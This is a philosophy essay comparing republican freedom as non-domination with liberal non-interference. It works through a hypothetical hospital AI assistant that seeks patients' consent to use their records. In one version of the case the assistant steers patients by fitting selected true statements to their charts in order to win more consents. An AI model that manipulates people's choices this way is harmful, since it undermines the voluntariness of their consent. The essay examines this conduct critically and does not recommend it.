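# Republican non-domination and consent to a system that could have steered the choice

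## What it means to say yes to a system that could have steered you

Neo-republican political philosophers understand freedom as non-domination. They hold that a person is dominated when another agent has the power to interfere in her choices more or less at will, whether or not the agent uses that power. The best-known neo-republicans are Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) traces the idea from the Roman republic to the revolutions of seventeenth-century England and eighteenth-century America and France. On the main rival view, freedom is non-interference, so only actual or likely interference makes a person less free.

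The two camps usually argue about large and lasting relationships, such as slave and master or citizen and despot, but the same dispute can arise over a single answer. Suppose someone says yes to a party that could have steered their answer but did not. To steer someone's answer is to influence it by choosing what to tell them, and how, in order to get a particular answer. Did the unused power take anything away from the person who said yes?

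### The records case

Ana is a patient at a hospital that wants to train an AI system on its patients' medical records. The hospital has promised not to use anyone's records this way without permission, and it has an AI assistant ask for that permission. The assistant uses a standard wording to tell patients what the records contain, which company will handle them, what could go wrong if they leaked, and that refusing will not affect anyone's care. When asked this way, 80 of every 100 patients say yes.

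The assistant could get the hospital more consents by using each patient's chart and past conversations to tailor what it says. It could talk mostly about encryption with a patient who worries about strangers reading her file, and mostly about the people the research might help with a patient who has just recovered from a serious illness. Everything it said could be true. With this tailored wording, 95 in 100 patients would say yes. If the wording put off none of the original 80, it would turn 15 of the 20 refusals into consents.

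Ana says yes. There are three versions of how that came about:

1. The assistant steered her. It fitted its words to what it knew about her in order to get a yes.
2. The assistant could have steered her and did not. It had the information and the skill, and no rule, technical lock or supervisor stood in its way. Only its own disposition, a product of its training, kept it to the standard wording.
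3. The assistant can only show a fixed form, which contains the standard wording and which it cannot alter.

Versions 2 and 3 look identical to Ana, who reads the same words on the same screen and gives the same answer in both. The difference is what could have happened if she had leaned toward no. Her refusal would have stood with the fixed form, but the assistant that held back would have had a three-in-four chance of turning it into a yes if it had tried. The question is whether this difference matters, and to what.

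In version 1, 80 of the 95 patients who agree to the fitted wording would have agreed to the standard one, so the odds are about five to one that Ana would have said yes anyway. Neither she nor the hospital can tell from her answer whether the steering made any difference. Anyone who thinks the assistant wronged her must decide whether it did so only if it changed her answer, or whether using the fitted wording on her was enough.

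### How realistic the case is

The figures are invented, though the 80% is close to what some hospitals see. *High Patient Willingness to Grant Broad Consent for Real-World Data Use* (2026) reports that 292 of 390 consecutive outpatients (74.9%) at one rheumatology clinic signed a form allowing research use of their health data. Hardly any asked about its content. The recorded reasons for not signing were things like lack of time, or having taken the form home and not returned it.

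What patients are told beforehand can greatly change how many consent. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 patients of a New York health system about software that listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note. After a brief explanation, 84 of them (81.6%) consented. After a fuller one, with details of the AI features, the data storage and the companies involved, 57 did (55.3%). The survey reached people through a research app and included hypothetical scenarios, so patients may not respond the same way in a consulting room. But a gap that large would let a hospital steer its patients without any personal tailoring, just by choosing the shorter script because more people agree to it. Ana's standard wording therefore has to be the full one, because otherwise version 3 would have steering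 built into the form.

Other changes of presentation seem to have little effect. In *Behavioral Economic Framing for Enrollment and Retention of Patients* (2025), a randomized trial of enrolment in remote blood pressure monitoring, 33.9% of patients consented under an opt-in framing and 37.5% under an opt-out framing. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was small enough that it could have missed an effect of ten percentage points. None of these three studies tested wording fitted to the individual patient, so the 95% remains an assumption, set high so that the power to steer is large.

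Using AI to ask people for consent is no longer hypothetical. *Consent-GPT* (Allen, Earp and colleagues, 2024) examines whether doctors may ethically delegate obtaining consent to a conversational AI, given that they already delegate much of it to junior colleagues who often lack the time and knowledge to do it well. A systematic review, *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (2026), found five papers that had tried AI in obtaining consent. In one of them, a randomized trial, patients who asked an early language model about a heart examination understood its risks better than patients informed by a physician. So there are reasons to want such an assistant other than getting more people to consent.

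Some of these systems fall between versions 2 and 3. In *RESPECT*, Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026) describe a consent assistant for research volunteers that writes its own sentences but draws their content from approved study documents, with a filter for questions it should not answer. They tested its accuracy and refusals but left its communication style for later work, though they expect the style of language models to influence what participants decide. This assistant has less room to steer than the one in version 2, but more than a printed form.

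### What a yes does

Consent changes what other people may do. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, likened it to magic because a person can remove someone else's obligation with a nod. In *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, Hurd writes that consent separates a dinner party from a trespass and a football game from a battery. In the records case, the hospital has a duty to Ana not to hand over her records. If her yes is valid, that duty ends and the hospital may hand them over without wronging her.

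Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, defines valid consent as consent that succeeds in releasing someone from a duty, so a person can say yes, sincerely and in writing, without releasing anyone from a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists the usual conditions for valid consent in medicine as competence, information and voluntariness. Competence is the capacity to make the decision, which a patient delirious with fever lacks. Information covers both what the asker discloses and what the patient understands, and philosophers disagree about how much the patient must understand when the asker has disclosed everything properly. Voluntariness excludes coercion, which philosophers usually define, roughly, as threatening a person that a refusal will leave her much worse off than she is now, or than she ought to be. On some accounts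 it also excludes offers so alluring that they cloud judgment.

Ana meets all of these conditions equally well in versions 2 and 3. She is an adult of sound mind, the assistant has told her what she needs to know and she has understood it, and nobody has threatened or dazzled her. As usually stated, the conditions cover her state of mind and what the asker did, but not what the asker could have done. Either the list has a gap, or an unused power has no bearing on whether consent is valid.

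This hospital has promised to ask, so it needs Ana's consent to be valid, whether or not asking is the best policy. For studies of anonymized health records, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consent raises the possibility that asking each patient protects nobody, since the main danger is a data breach and few patients can judge how likely one is. It may well be better policy to protect patients with legal and technical safeguards and decide democratically whether to accept the remaining risk.

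### Which kind of freedom is at stake

The claim that Ana may have been less than free when she answered is about social freedom, which depends on how a person stands to other agents and what they do, or can do, to her choices. It is not about free will. Whether human beings ever choose freely, given their brains and the laws of nature, has the same answer in all three versions. Pettit sets that question aside, along with what he calls ethical freedom, which a person loses through weakness of will.

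Discussions of social freedom usually start with Isaiah Berlin's Oxford lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), which separated two questions. The first is how much a person can do without interference from others, and the answer measures her negative liberty. The second is who or what controls her, and it leads to positive liberty, which Berlin derived from the wish to be one's own master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) illustrates the contrast with a smoker who drives across town to buy cigarettes, knowing that the detour will make her miss a train she cares about. Her negative liberty is complete because nobody blocks her way, but she may still feel controlled by her craving.

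Berlin held that negative liberty concerns the extent of control, not its source, and he accepted that a liberal-minded despot could therefore leave his subjects a great deal of it. An assistant that could steer every patient but steers none resembles such a despot on a small scale. By Berlin's measure, Ana has as much negative liberty in version 2 as in version 3, because nobody interferes with her in either.

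Berlin also warned about positive liberty. He argued that overriding people's wishes for their own good is different from claiming that, because a wiser self inside them wants what they are resisting, they have really chosen it. The hospital might be tempted to make such a claim, reasoning that most patients approve of medical research, so the 15 whom the fitted wording would win over are only being helped to act on values they already hold. Berlin would reply that the hospital may think it knows what is good for these patients, but it cannot turn its own judgment into their decision.

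### Three questions about Ana's yes

It is easy to run together three things that one might ask about her answer.

Whether Ana's yes was her own is a question about how she came to want what she chose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Christman holds that positive liberty depends on whether a desire came from reflection on the available options or from pressure, manipulation or ignorance, regardless of what the desire is for. His test can count against version 1 but does not distinguish version 2 from version 3. Many defenders of negative liberty would say that the origin of Ana's desires has no bearing on her liberty.

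Whether consent is valid determines what the hospital may now do, and the answer can differ from the answer about ownership. A patient may say yes out of a lifelong deference to doctors that she has never examined, but few people would conclude that her consent is invalid. Those who apply the usual conditions will call Ana's consent valid in both version 2 and version 3. Bioethicists rarely explore the idea that the point of requiring consent is to keep patients out of the arbitrary control of others, but someone who accepts it has at least a reason to hesitate over version 2.

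Whether Ana was free of domination when she consented depends on the power the other party held. Consent can be free of domination and still be invalid. A feverish patient who taps "yes" on the fixed form has not given valid consent, although the assistant had no power to steer her. Republicans hold that an uncontrolled power to interfere with Ana's choice makes her unfree even if it is never used. If steering counts as interference, they will find domination in version 2 and none in version 3. Defenders of non-interference reply that she is no less free in version 2 unless the assistant was likely to use its power.

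## The republican view that an unused power over a choice makes it unfree

Roman law divided people into free persons and slaves. The *Digest*, the emperor Justinian's sixth-century compilation of legal writings, defines a slave as a person who is, contrary to nature, under someone else's dominion. A free person is *sui iuris*, able to act in their own right. The definition of a slave does not depend on how the master behaves, so someone whose master was too kind or too lazy to give orders was still a slave. Republicans hold that such a slave was unfree because of what the master could do, and that anyone whose choices are in another's power is unfree for the same reason, on a smaller scale.

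### How the idea was lost and recovered

Skinner, in *A Third Concept of Liberty* (2001), traces how the Roman definitions entered English politics. Henry de Bracton adopted them in his treatise on English law of about 1260, and lawyers in the early Stuart Parliaments quoted Bracton against the crown. In the Petition of Right of 1628, Parliament accused Charles I of forcing his subjects to lend him money and imprisoning some of them without showing cause. Skinner argues that the king's critics were even more troubled by the claim that he could take away their liberties at his own discretion. If he could, their liberties were only licences that he had not yet withdrawn, not rights. Thomas Hobbes thought this argument dangerous and confused, and he defined liberty as merely the absence of external impediments partly to discredit it.

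Skinner's *Liberty before Liberalism* (1998) brought the discarded theory back into discussion. Dawson and de Dijn, in *Rethinking Liberty before Liberalism*, credit the book with transforming both the history of political thought and political theory. Skinner's later *Liberty as Independence* (2025) argues that until the late eighteenth century, writers in English widely agreed that being free means not being subject to arbitrary power. By the early nineteenth century, the prevailing view was that freedom is simply the absence of restraint. Some historians connect the change with the growth of commerce. Skinner attributes it to panic about democracy, after revolutionaries in America and France had used the older idea to demand self-rule. If he is right, the older view was abandoned for political reasons, so its disappearance is not evidence against it, though this does not show that the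 view is true.

Skinner also argues briefly for the view in the 2025 book. He holds that one has to ask whether someone is a free person before asking whether they are free to do a particular thing, an order he had not yet given the questions in 1998. Someone with a master does everything partly by the master's permission, whether spoken or silent, so each act is the product of two wills, only one of which is their own. A free person can face restrictions and still be a free person. On this view, restriction is neither necessary nor sufficient for being unfree.

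People who know that they depend on someone else's will also behave differently. Skinner takes this point from the Roman historians Sallust and Tacitus, who described life under absolute rulers. Subjects censor themselves, and the most able hide their talents, because a ruler may see another person's excellence as a slight. They also cannot keep themselves from flattery. Tacitus writes that senators under the emperor Tiberius competed to propose the most abject motions, and that Tiberius would leave the Senate house muttering in Greek about how ready these men were to be slaves. The senators knew their position and did what they thought he expected, though nobody had threatened them.

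Self-censorship of this kind depends on what people know. In version 2, Ana does not know that the assistant could have fitted its words to her chart, so she does not censor herself. If the hospital told patients about this power, some might start keeping things from the assistant, even if it never steered anyone. In his lecture, Skinner sometimes attributes the loss of liberty to people's awareness of the power and sometimes to its mere existence. Only the claim about existence can show that Ana was unfree, and it rests on the argument about permission.

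### The kindly master and the doll's house

Pettit extends the Roman example to a husband whose law or culture gives him powers that his wife lacks, and to an employer who may fire staff at will. The husband and the employer may be kind, and may even wish they did not have the power, but the wife and the employee still get their way only as long as the kindness lasts. Pettit's most frequent example is Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. In Prospect's summary, which introduces an interview with Pettit, her husband Torvald has tremendous power over her but denies her nothing, and Pettit's verdict is that she lives under his thumb. Ibsen's Torvald is not quite so indulgent, since he has forbidden Nora to eat macaroons, which she eats in secret and lies to him about.

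These examples are powerful, but they involve other wrongs besides unused power. As Laborde (2025) points out in *Liberty, Slavery and Dependency*, enslaved people suffered worse things than dependence on a master's will. Their owners treated them as things to buy, sell and kill, and stripped them of family and identity. A reader who feels sure that the kindly master's slave is unfree may be responding partly to these wrongs, and not just to the unused power. To apply the view to something as minor as a consent form, republicans need a definition that isolates the power, and an argument for it that doesn't rely on slavery.

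### What counts as domination

Most later writers start from the definition in Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), on which one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices open to the other.

The word "capacity" means that others' willingness to interfere doesn't matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), freedom has to be robust, which means that a person must be not only left alone as things are but also protected in possible situations where others would very much like to interfere.

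"Arbitrary" meant that nothing forced the holder of a power to take account of the interests and opinions of the people it affected. The phrase "certain choices" allows domination to be partial. For example, an employer may dominate a worker's choices about what to say in public but have no power over whom the worker marries.

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled" because the old word sounded too much like a moral verdict. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) still warns that an arbitrary power of interference is an unchecked one, which is different from a power to interfere wrongly. The new word also changes the test from whether a power tracks people's interests to whether they control it. If a regulator forced the hospital's assistant to serve patients' interests but gave the patients no say, the arrangement might pass the first test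 but would fail the second. The change brings Pettit closer to the historical writers, who, according to Skinner, never contrasted arbitrary power with the tracking of interests.

Control in this sense is more than influence. On Pettit's account of democracy, citizens control their government when their influence on it also imposes a direction they find acceptable. If patients complain about the assistant and the hospital reacts unpredictably, sometimes with a plainer script and sometimes with a more persuasive one, the patients have influence but no control. They would have control if their complaints reliably produced the plainer script they asked for.

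Interference that a person controls does not dominate that person. A drinker might give a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and tell the friend to return it only with at least a day's notice. If the drinker asks for the key that evening, the friend will refuse, but only because the drinker told them to.

Someone who dominates a choice controls it even if they do nothing. Pettit distinguishes active control from control on standby. An agent has active control if they block an option, or would block it if the other person picked it. An agent on standby has no such plan, but could block the option if they decided to. The other person then chooses as they wish, but only because the agent lets them.

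Pettit counts three ways of interfering with an option: removing it, replacing it and misrepresenting it. He also counts credible threats to do any of these. Someone can remove an option by force or just by controlling an agenda. Replacing an option usually means attaching a penalty to it, so that speaking out becomes the different option of speaking out and probably losing one's job. Offering a reward that the person can refuse doesn't replace the option, because the original is still available. Misrepresenting an option means deceiving someone about it or manipulating how they perceive or understand it. In a Cambridge lecture, *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, Pettit (2009) pictured options as doors that someone else can lock, jam or hide.

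The assistant could not have stopped Ana from refusing or penalized her for it, so if steering her would have been interference, it would have been interference by misrepresentation.

### Hobbes, Berlin and the republicans

People who agree that outside hindrances make a choice unfree can still disagree about which hindrances do. Pettit separates the possible positions with three yes-or-no questions. The possible answers give eight theories, and he thinks three of them stand out.

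| Theory | Must the hindrance prevent the person from taking an option? | Must it affect the option they prefer? | Must it give another agent control over the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes: freedom as non-frustration | Yes | Yes | No; even a natural obstacle will do |
| Berlin: freedom as non-interference | No; replacing or misrepresenting an option is enough | No; any option counts | No, though another agent must impose it |
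| Republicans: freedom as non-domination | No; replacing or misrepresenting an option is enough | No; any option counts | Yes, but the agent need not use the control |

Hobbes held to his view even where it looks odd. His opponent John Bramhall asked about a man who is deciding whether to play tennis and does not know that someone has closed the door of the court. Hobbes replied that the closed door does not impede the man until he has a will to play.

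The same three questions apply to Ana's case. She said yes, but the assistant could have interfered with her option to say no. For Hobbes, she chose freely because she did what she wanted and nothing stopped her. For Berlin, a choice is free only if every option is open, including those not chosen, and in version 2 every option was open. The republicans agree with Berlin that her option to refuse matters, and disagree only about whether it is enough that the assistant did not interfere with it.

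Republicans insist that domination requires another agent, but illness, poverty and ignorance still matter to freedom. Pettit holds that someone who lacks the capacity to take an option is not even a candidate for freedom in that choice. If a fever leaves a patient without that capacity, the problem comes before any question about who controls her.

### The argument from the doorkeeper

Berlin had an argument against Hobbes, and Pettit turned it against Berlin, first in the 2009 lecture and then in a paper of 2011. It runs in seven steps:

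1. Suppose that a person is free as long as nobody blocks the option they prefer.
2. Then a prisoner who longs to leave can become free by ceasing to want to leave.
3. That is absurd. Freedom must therefore require every door to be open, including doors that the person has no wish to use.
4. Suppose, then, that a person is free as long as every door is open.
5. Then someone whose doorkeeper is inclined to shut a door can become free by flattering the doorkeeper until the inclination passes.
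6. That is absurd as well, because people do not free themselves by fawning.
7. Freedom must therefore require that the doors be open and that there be no doorkeeper with the power to shut them.

Steps 1 to 3 are Berlin's and are usually called the adaptation argument, because the prisoner adapts to the prison. The remaining steps are the ingratiation argument.

Pettit also put the three positions in terms of probabilities, and some invented numbers show how they differ. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose option A or option B, and a hostile doorkeeper would certainly block B but never A. Hobbes looks at the overall chance of being blocked, which weights the chance of a block on each option by the chance of choosing it. Here that is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1, or 50%. Berlin looks at the chance of a block on each option if the person were to choose it. Republicans look at that same chance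 on the supposition that the doorkeeper is hostile.

| What happens | Hobbes: overall chance of meeting a block | Berlin: chance of a block if the person chose B | Republicans: the same chance if the doorkeeper were hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| The person stops wanting B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| The person still wants B half the time, but charms the doorkeeper | 0% | 0% | 100% |
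| The doorkeeper loses the power to block B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

By Hobbes's measure, giving up on B leaves a person as free as getting it would. By Berlin's measure, giving up on B changes nothing, but charming the doorkeeper makes a person as free as getting rid of him would. Only the republican measure stays at 100% until the doorkeeper's power is gone. Defenders of non-interference reply that the republican column describes a hostility that may be extremely unlikely, and that the actual chances are what matter.

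### Whether flattery is like giving up

The argument works only if steps 5 and 6 are as absurd as steps 2 and 3, which is not obvious. A prisoner who no longer wants to leave still cannot leave, whereas a person who has charmed the doorkeeper can go through the door. Danaher (2013), in *Freedom*, gives a sympathetic account of Pettit's argument but still finds this absurdity less compelling than Berlin's.

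Danaher also discusses a complication that Pettit raises. Someone may try to be pleasant company so that a friend will take them on a weekend hike. This is ingratiation, but it gives the person an option they did not have before, and nobody would call them unfree. A wife who charms a husband with legal power over her seems to be doing the same thing. Danaher's explanation is that the wife, unlike the hiker, cannot act without her husband's goodwill, because law and custom subject her to his will. The difference is real, but the explanation already assumes that being subject to someone's will makes a person unfree, so it will not convince anyone who doubts this that the wife's case is absurd.

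A better way to separate the two cases is to ask whose decision it is. Hiking with a friend requires the friend's agreement because the friend's company is theirs to give. Whether a wife leaves the house, or what she says in public, is not her husband's to decide. Refusing to share one's medical records seems to be the same kind of choice as the wife's. This supports step 6 for the cases republicans care about, but the argument now depends on a prior view about which decisions belong to whom. Pettit tries to keep that kind of view out of the definition of freedom.

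Berlin could also reject the comparison between a person's own preferences and other people's. He might say that a person's freedom should not vary with their own wishes because freedom concerns their external circumstances, which include other people's intentions. He could then consistently say that the prisoner gains no freedom by changing his own wishes but gains a lot if the warder's intentions change in his favour. Pettit treats the two kinds of preference alike when he writes that people with free speech can choose to speak or stay silent whatever they or anyone else prefers, and Berlin would want him to justify that.

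A defender of non-interference can also reply that people who must flatter a doorkeeper have lost an option, that of going through the door without flattering him. This explains some of our distaste for the toady without appealing to unused power. But neither this reply nor the ingratiation argument explains the case of a doorkeeper who was friendly from the start, since nobody has flattered him. Ana's case is of this kind, because she did nothing to win the assistant's restraint.

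A different argument from the same lecture does cover her. Berlin valued negative liberty because it gives each person an area in which they are their own master and need not account to anyone for what they do. Pettit replies that open doors do not provide this if they depend on someone's goodwill. Even if a well-disposed doorkeeper has no wish about which door a person takes, the person is still subject to whatever wish the doorkeeper would form if that goodwill failed. The eighteenth-century radical Richard Price had made the same complaint about liberties that people owe to a ruler's "accidental mildness".

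This argument supports the republican view better than the charge of absurdity does. It is based on Berlin's own reason for caring about freedom and what would satisfy that reason, and it doesn't depend on examples of slaves or flatterers. It will not persuade someone who cares only about how many options are open and how likely they are to stay open. But for anyone who wants to be the one who decides, a choice that stands only because another party allowed it lacks something, however reliable that party is.

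### Degrees of domination

Domination of a choice comes in degrees, and Pettit lists several ways it can vary. The powerful agent may like or dislike interfering, may or may not use the power, and may have milder or harsher ways of interfering. The power may come from a passing opportunity, like a mugger's, or from a lasting advantage, and Pettit names ill health as one of the conditions that can expose people to such power. Interfering may also be more or less difficult and dangerous.

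The assistant in version 2 scores high on some of these and low on others. Its advantage over Ana lasts as long as the hospital runs it and she is a patient there, and it would lose nothing and risk nothing by using that advantage. But the assistant doesn't use the advantage, and what it could do with it is mild compared with firing someone or locking them in. Laborde notes that admitting degrees may mean giving up the neat Roman division, on which a person is simply free or unfree. That division would be hard to keep here, since it is more plausible that version 2 takes a little of Ana's freedom than that it makes her a slave.

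Laborde also points out that the proudly independent citizen of the Roman tradition relied on women who raised and fed him, so not every kind of dependence can be a loss of freedom. Republicans object to unequal, unaccountable power, not to the mere fact that a sick person depends on nurses, surgeons and pharmacists.

### Free choices and free persons

Almost everyone has some power to interfere with almost everyone else, so critics object that republicans must find domination everywhere. Pettit answers in part that dominating a choice is always somewhat bad, but is undoubtedly objectionable only when it amounts to dominating a person.

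Whether an unused power over a choice makes it unfree depends on which choice is at stake. Pettit calls the important choices the basic liberties. People need these choices to live well in their society, and everyone must be able to make them at the same time. Driving on whichever side of the road one likes is Pettit's example of a choice that fails this test, since people cannot all do it together. Addressing an assembled audience whenever one likes also fails, because nobody would enjoy it if everyone did it at once. Pettit's basic liberties for modern societies include managing one's own affairs, associating with others, moving house and making contracts. Each society's laws and courts work out the details. Deciding who may use one's medical records seems to come under managing one's own affairs, at least where hospitals have committed to asking.

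People also need enough security in these choices, which Pettit judges by what he calls the eyeball test. A free person can look others in the eye without having good reason, based on the others' power to interfere, for fear or deference. Because the test concerns reasons rather than actual feelings, a timid person may be free despite fearing people who can do nothing to them, and a person who defies a tyrant without fear may still be unfree. The test does not require complete protection. Pettit allows that people may need no protection against interference that imposes only trivial penalties, and that social norms or the prospect of being shunned may be enough to restrain the powerful.

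By this standard, a single consent form probably does not make Ana an unfree person. She seems to have little reason to fear or defer to an assistant that could, at worst, use selected truths to talk her into sharing her records. The answer might change if the same assistant also asked the questions about her surgery, medication and bills, knowing as much about her and being as free to choose its words. A patient who knew that would have some reason to be careful around it. Republicans can therefore say that Ana's choice in version 2 was unfree without saying that she was an unfree person, and they can defend only the narrower claim when the assistant asks a single question about records.

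### Domination that nobody notices

Ana could be less free in one of versions 2 and 3 even though she cannot tell them apart, because people can lose things without noticing, as someone does whose passport expires in a drawer. Pettit considers a person who learns only afterwards that someone else had the power, for a time, to interfere in their basic liberties. That person will recognize that they were badly placed then, although they felt nothing. Domination is usually common knowledge and usually causes fear or deference, but in Pettit's view neither the knowledge nor the reaction is part of domination itself.

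Pettit holds that the party with the power, by contrast, must be aware of having the means to interfere in order to dominate someone. A person who has the means without knowing it is not actually able to interfere. This condition is easy to meet in a household or a workplace. In version 2, it requires an agent that knows what the assistant can do, and it is open to dispute whether the assistant itself could be that agent. The hospital certainly could be, if its staff know how much they would gain from tailored wording and are free to order it.

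### The verdict on Ana's three yeses

In version 1, the assistant steered Ana. If fitting true statements to a patient's worries can count as misrepresentation, both Berlin and the republicans will say that the assistant interfered with her choice, even though she would probably have agreed anyway. Republicans will add that the assistant already had uncontrolled power over her choice before it said anything.

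Berlin and the republicans disagree about version 2. Berlin's measure is the chance that the assistant, given its actual disposition, would have steered Ana if she had leaned toward no. That chance is about zero. Republicans ask what the chance would be if the assistant were disposed to get people to consent. It would then certainly have tried to steer her, and it would have succeeded three times in four. Only its actual disposition prevented this, and republicans do not accept the good will of the powerful as a check on their power. They conclude that Ana's yes was her own only because the assistant allowed it to be, and that her choice was to that extent unfree.

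In version 3 the assistant has no power to steer her choice, whatever it might be disposed to do, so it does not dominate her. But someone wrote the form, and if the hospital can replace it tomorrow with a shorter and more persuasive one, and neither patients nor anyone acting for them can object, then locking the assistant's wording has left the power to steer with the hospital.

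## The liberal view that only likely interference reduces freedom

Republicans argue that freedom cannot simply be non-interference, because a kindly master's slave is unfree even though the master does not interfere. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that this refutes only a crude version of the non-interference view. In Carter's *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) and Kramer's *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), a person's freedom depends partly on what others would probably do to them, so even a kindly master's slave has usually lost a good deal of it. Carter and Kramer disagree with republicans mainly about powers that nobody is at all likely to use, such as the assistant's power in version 2.

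### Actions that a person can perform together

Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, starts with single actions. A person is free to do something if they are able to do it. They are unfree to do it if they would be able to but for other people's actions or dispositions to act. If nature alone prevents them, they are merely unable to do it, not unfree. Kramer's inability to run a mile in under three minutes is an example.

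He needs the third category because he wants to measure a person's overall freedom as a fraction. Nature stops people from doing infinitely many things, such as flying around the galaxy once, twice or a hundred times. If these counted as either freedoms or unfreedoms, the fraction would contain infinite quantities and could not measure overall freedom.

The fraction is calculated from combinations of actions that a person can perform at once or in sequence. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, illustrates this with a highwayman who demands your money or your life. You can still keep either one, but no longer both. Similarly, a slave who must flatter the master to be left alone can speak rudely or go unpunished, but not both.

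On both Kramer's and Carter's measures, a likelier punishment takes away more freedom. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a slave can speak politely or rudely in the morning, and can walk into town or stay at home in the afternoon. Without interference, there are four ways to spend the day. A master who always locks up a rude slave removes one of them, speaking rudely and then going to town, and leaves three. A master who would do so only one time in ten leaves an average of 3.9. The real measures are far more complicated. Kramer, for instance, gives extra weight to important liberties, while Carter leaves out judgments of importance.

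This gives liberals an answer to the ingratiation argument, the objection that on their view people can free themselves by flattery. Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, explains the answer with one of Kramer's examples. Barry, a bully, won't let Ernest eat an apple now, but will let him eat it later if he grovels in the meantime. Grovelling gets Ernest the apple but no new freedom, because he was free from the start to grovel and then eat. Barry took away Ernest's freedom to eat the apple without grovelling, and grovelling does not restore it.

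On this account, whether the slave is unfree depends on how masters tend to behave. Harbour (2012), in *Non-domination and pure negative liberty*, makes this objection to Carter and Kramer. Boccacci borrows Harbour's example of a slave whose master asks for little and provides plenty, and who would be destitute if freed. By the liberal measure, freeing this slave could make them less free. Few readers will be comfortable with that result, even if liberals add that slavery wrongs people in other ways.

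### The gentle giant

Kramer's main counterargument is a story about a giant. In Boccacci's retelling, she is born in a village and is strong and intelligent enough to subjugate everyone in it. She loathes the idea and moves to distant hills so that she will never meet anyone. The chance that she will interfere with the villagers is practically zero, but she could come back and rule them whenever she liked. Republicans must therefore say that she makes the villagers unfree.

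Kramer finds this absurd. The giant doesn't oblige anyone to adjust their behaviour to her wishes, so her neighbours have lost no significant freedom. He adds that such power might also come from talents or ancestry that would attract loyal followers if the person allowed it.

The distance of the hills in this story is itself a kind of protection. An example by the philosopher Boudewijn de Bruin, which Boccacci quotes, removes that distance. Sue can reach her flat only by lift. Tania stands in front of the button and is strong enough to keep Sue from pressing it, and the country has no working laws. But whenever Sue approaches, Tania steps aside. De Bruin holds that Sue has just as much liberal freedom as she would if Tania did not exist, but less republican freedom.

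It is harder to feel sure that Sue has lost nothing than that the villagers have lost nothing. This may be because the republicans are right, or because readers don't fully believe the story. People who block lift buttons in lawless countries are usually dangerous, and a reader who still imagines a small chance that Tania will refuse to move is imagining a loss that liberals also count. Both examples depend on a certainty about someone's character that people rarely have, so intuitions about them are weak evidence for either side.

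### Improbable or out of reach

In *Freedom from Fear* (2007), which Goldwater (2020) quotes and criticizes in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson make a general case that freedom is the absence of *probable* impediments, because it is rational to fear interference only as far as it is likely. They imagine wanting to paint their house white in a city that forbids it. If only actual interference reduced their freedom, they would be free until a constable knocked on the door, which seems too late. But they would be unfree wherever a constable might conceivably turn up if any possible interference counted, and that seems too early. On their view, Ana would have to know how likely the assistant was to steer her before she could say whether it had made her less free.

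Pettit replied to Goodin and Jackson in *Freedom and Probability* (2008), and to Carter and Kramer in another essay that year. As Moen explains his position, uncontrolled interference must be inaccessible to other people, meaning that it is outside their power and not just very improbable. Pettit therefore denies that good laws bring about non-domination by lowering the chance of interference. In his view, people are undominated as soon as the right institutions exist, because being undominated consists in living under their protection.

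Two imaginary assistants illustrate the difference. A clumsy one tries to steer every patient who leans toward no, and succeeds with 0.75% of them. A skilled one tries with only 1% of these patients, but succeeds three times in four. Either way, each patient has a 0.75% chance of being steered to a yes, so someone who counts only probabilities must treat the two assistants alike. For Pettit, only the skilled assistant has much power over patients, because it could steer most of them but usually refrains from trying, while the clumsy one tries and nearly always fails.

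However, republicans cannot avoid probabilities entirely. Pettit and Skinner say they want to stop people from interfering *with impunity*, not to make interference impossible. But as Moen notes, citing Keith Dowding, people often get away with breaking the law. Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett therefore offer a moderate republicanism, on which it is enough for everyone to know that the law generally punishes offenders. The word "generally" makes this a claim about probability. So republicans accept a low chance of interference as protection when punishment keeps it low, but not when it depends on the goodwill of the powerful.

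Liberals can fairly ask why it should matter whether goodwill or law makes interference unlikely, if the chance is the same. The fickleness of goodwill doesn't answer them, because they already account for it when they estimate future chances. Republicans need a reason that would still apply if the goodwill were steady, and their only one is that the powerful person, not the law, would then be deciding what others may do.

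### Whether there could be a lucky slave

Republicans, Carter and Kramer all accept that a slave could be lucky enough to suffer no actual interference. Goldwater argues in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* that such a slave is impossible.

Goldwater argues that an enforced law interferes even with people who obey it, just as a prison wall interferes even with a prisoner who sits still all day. Where slavery is legal, the law therefore interferes with slaves at every moment, however indulgent their masters are. A master's tolerance of a forbidden act does not make the slave free to do it, any more than a mobster's permission makes someone free to commit murder.

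Suppose the slave also wants to take a job elsewhere, denounce slavery in public or keep a child from being sold. If the master allows all of this, including leaving, the slave is no longer a slave, and if the master refuses, he interferes. Goldwater thinks the example seems possible only because readers picture a slave who never wants anything the master would forbid. This is the old example of the contented slave, which was meant to show that people cannot free themselves by giving up their wishes. Goldwater makes the same objection to Pettit's use of Nora, whose husband indulges her only in what her society accepts for a banker's wife.

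Moen, writing in the same journal three years later, keeps Carter and Kramer's use of probabilities and thinks the rival theories would mostly recommend the same institutions. Reliable legal rights make interference less likely, and they also let people look each other in the eye without fear, which is Pettit's test. The recommendations would differ only if republicans demanded protection so robust that it closed off more courses of action than it secured. Moen argues that such protection would require citizens to watch their government so closely that the state would have to promote a politically active way of life. Pettit could not accept this, because he wants the state to be neutral between ways of life.

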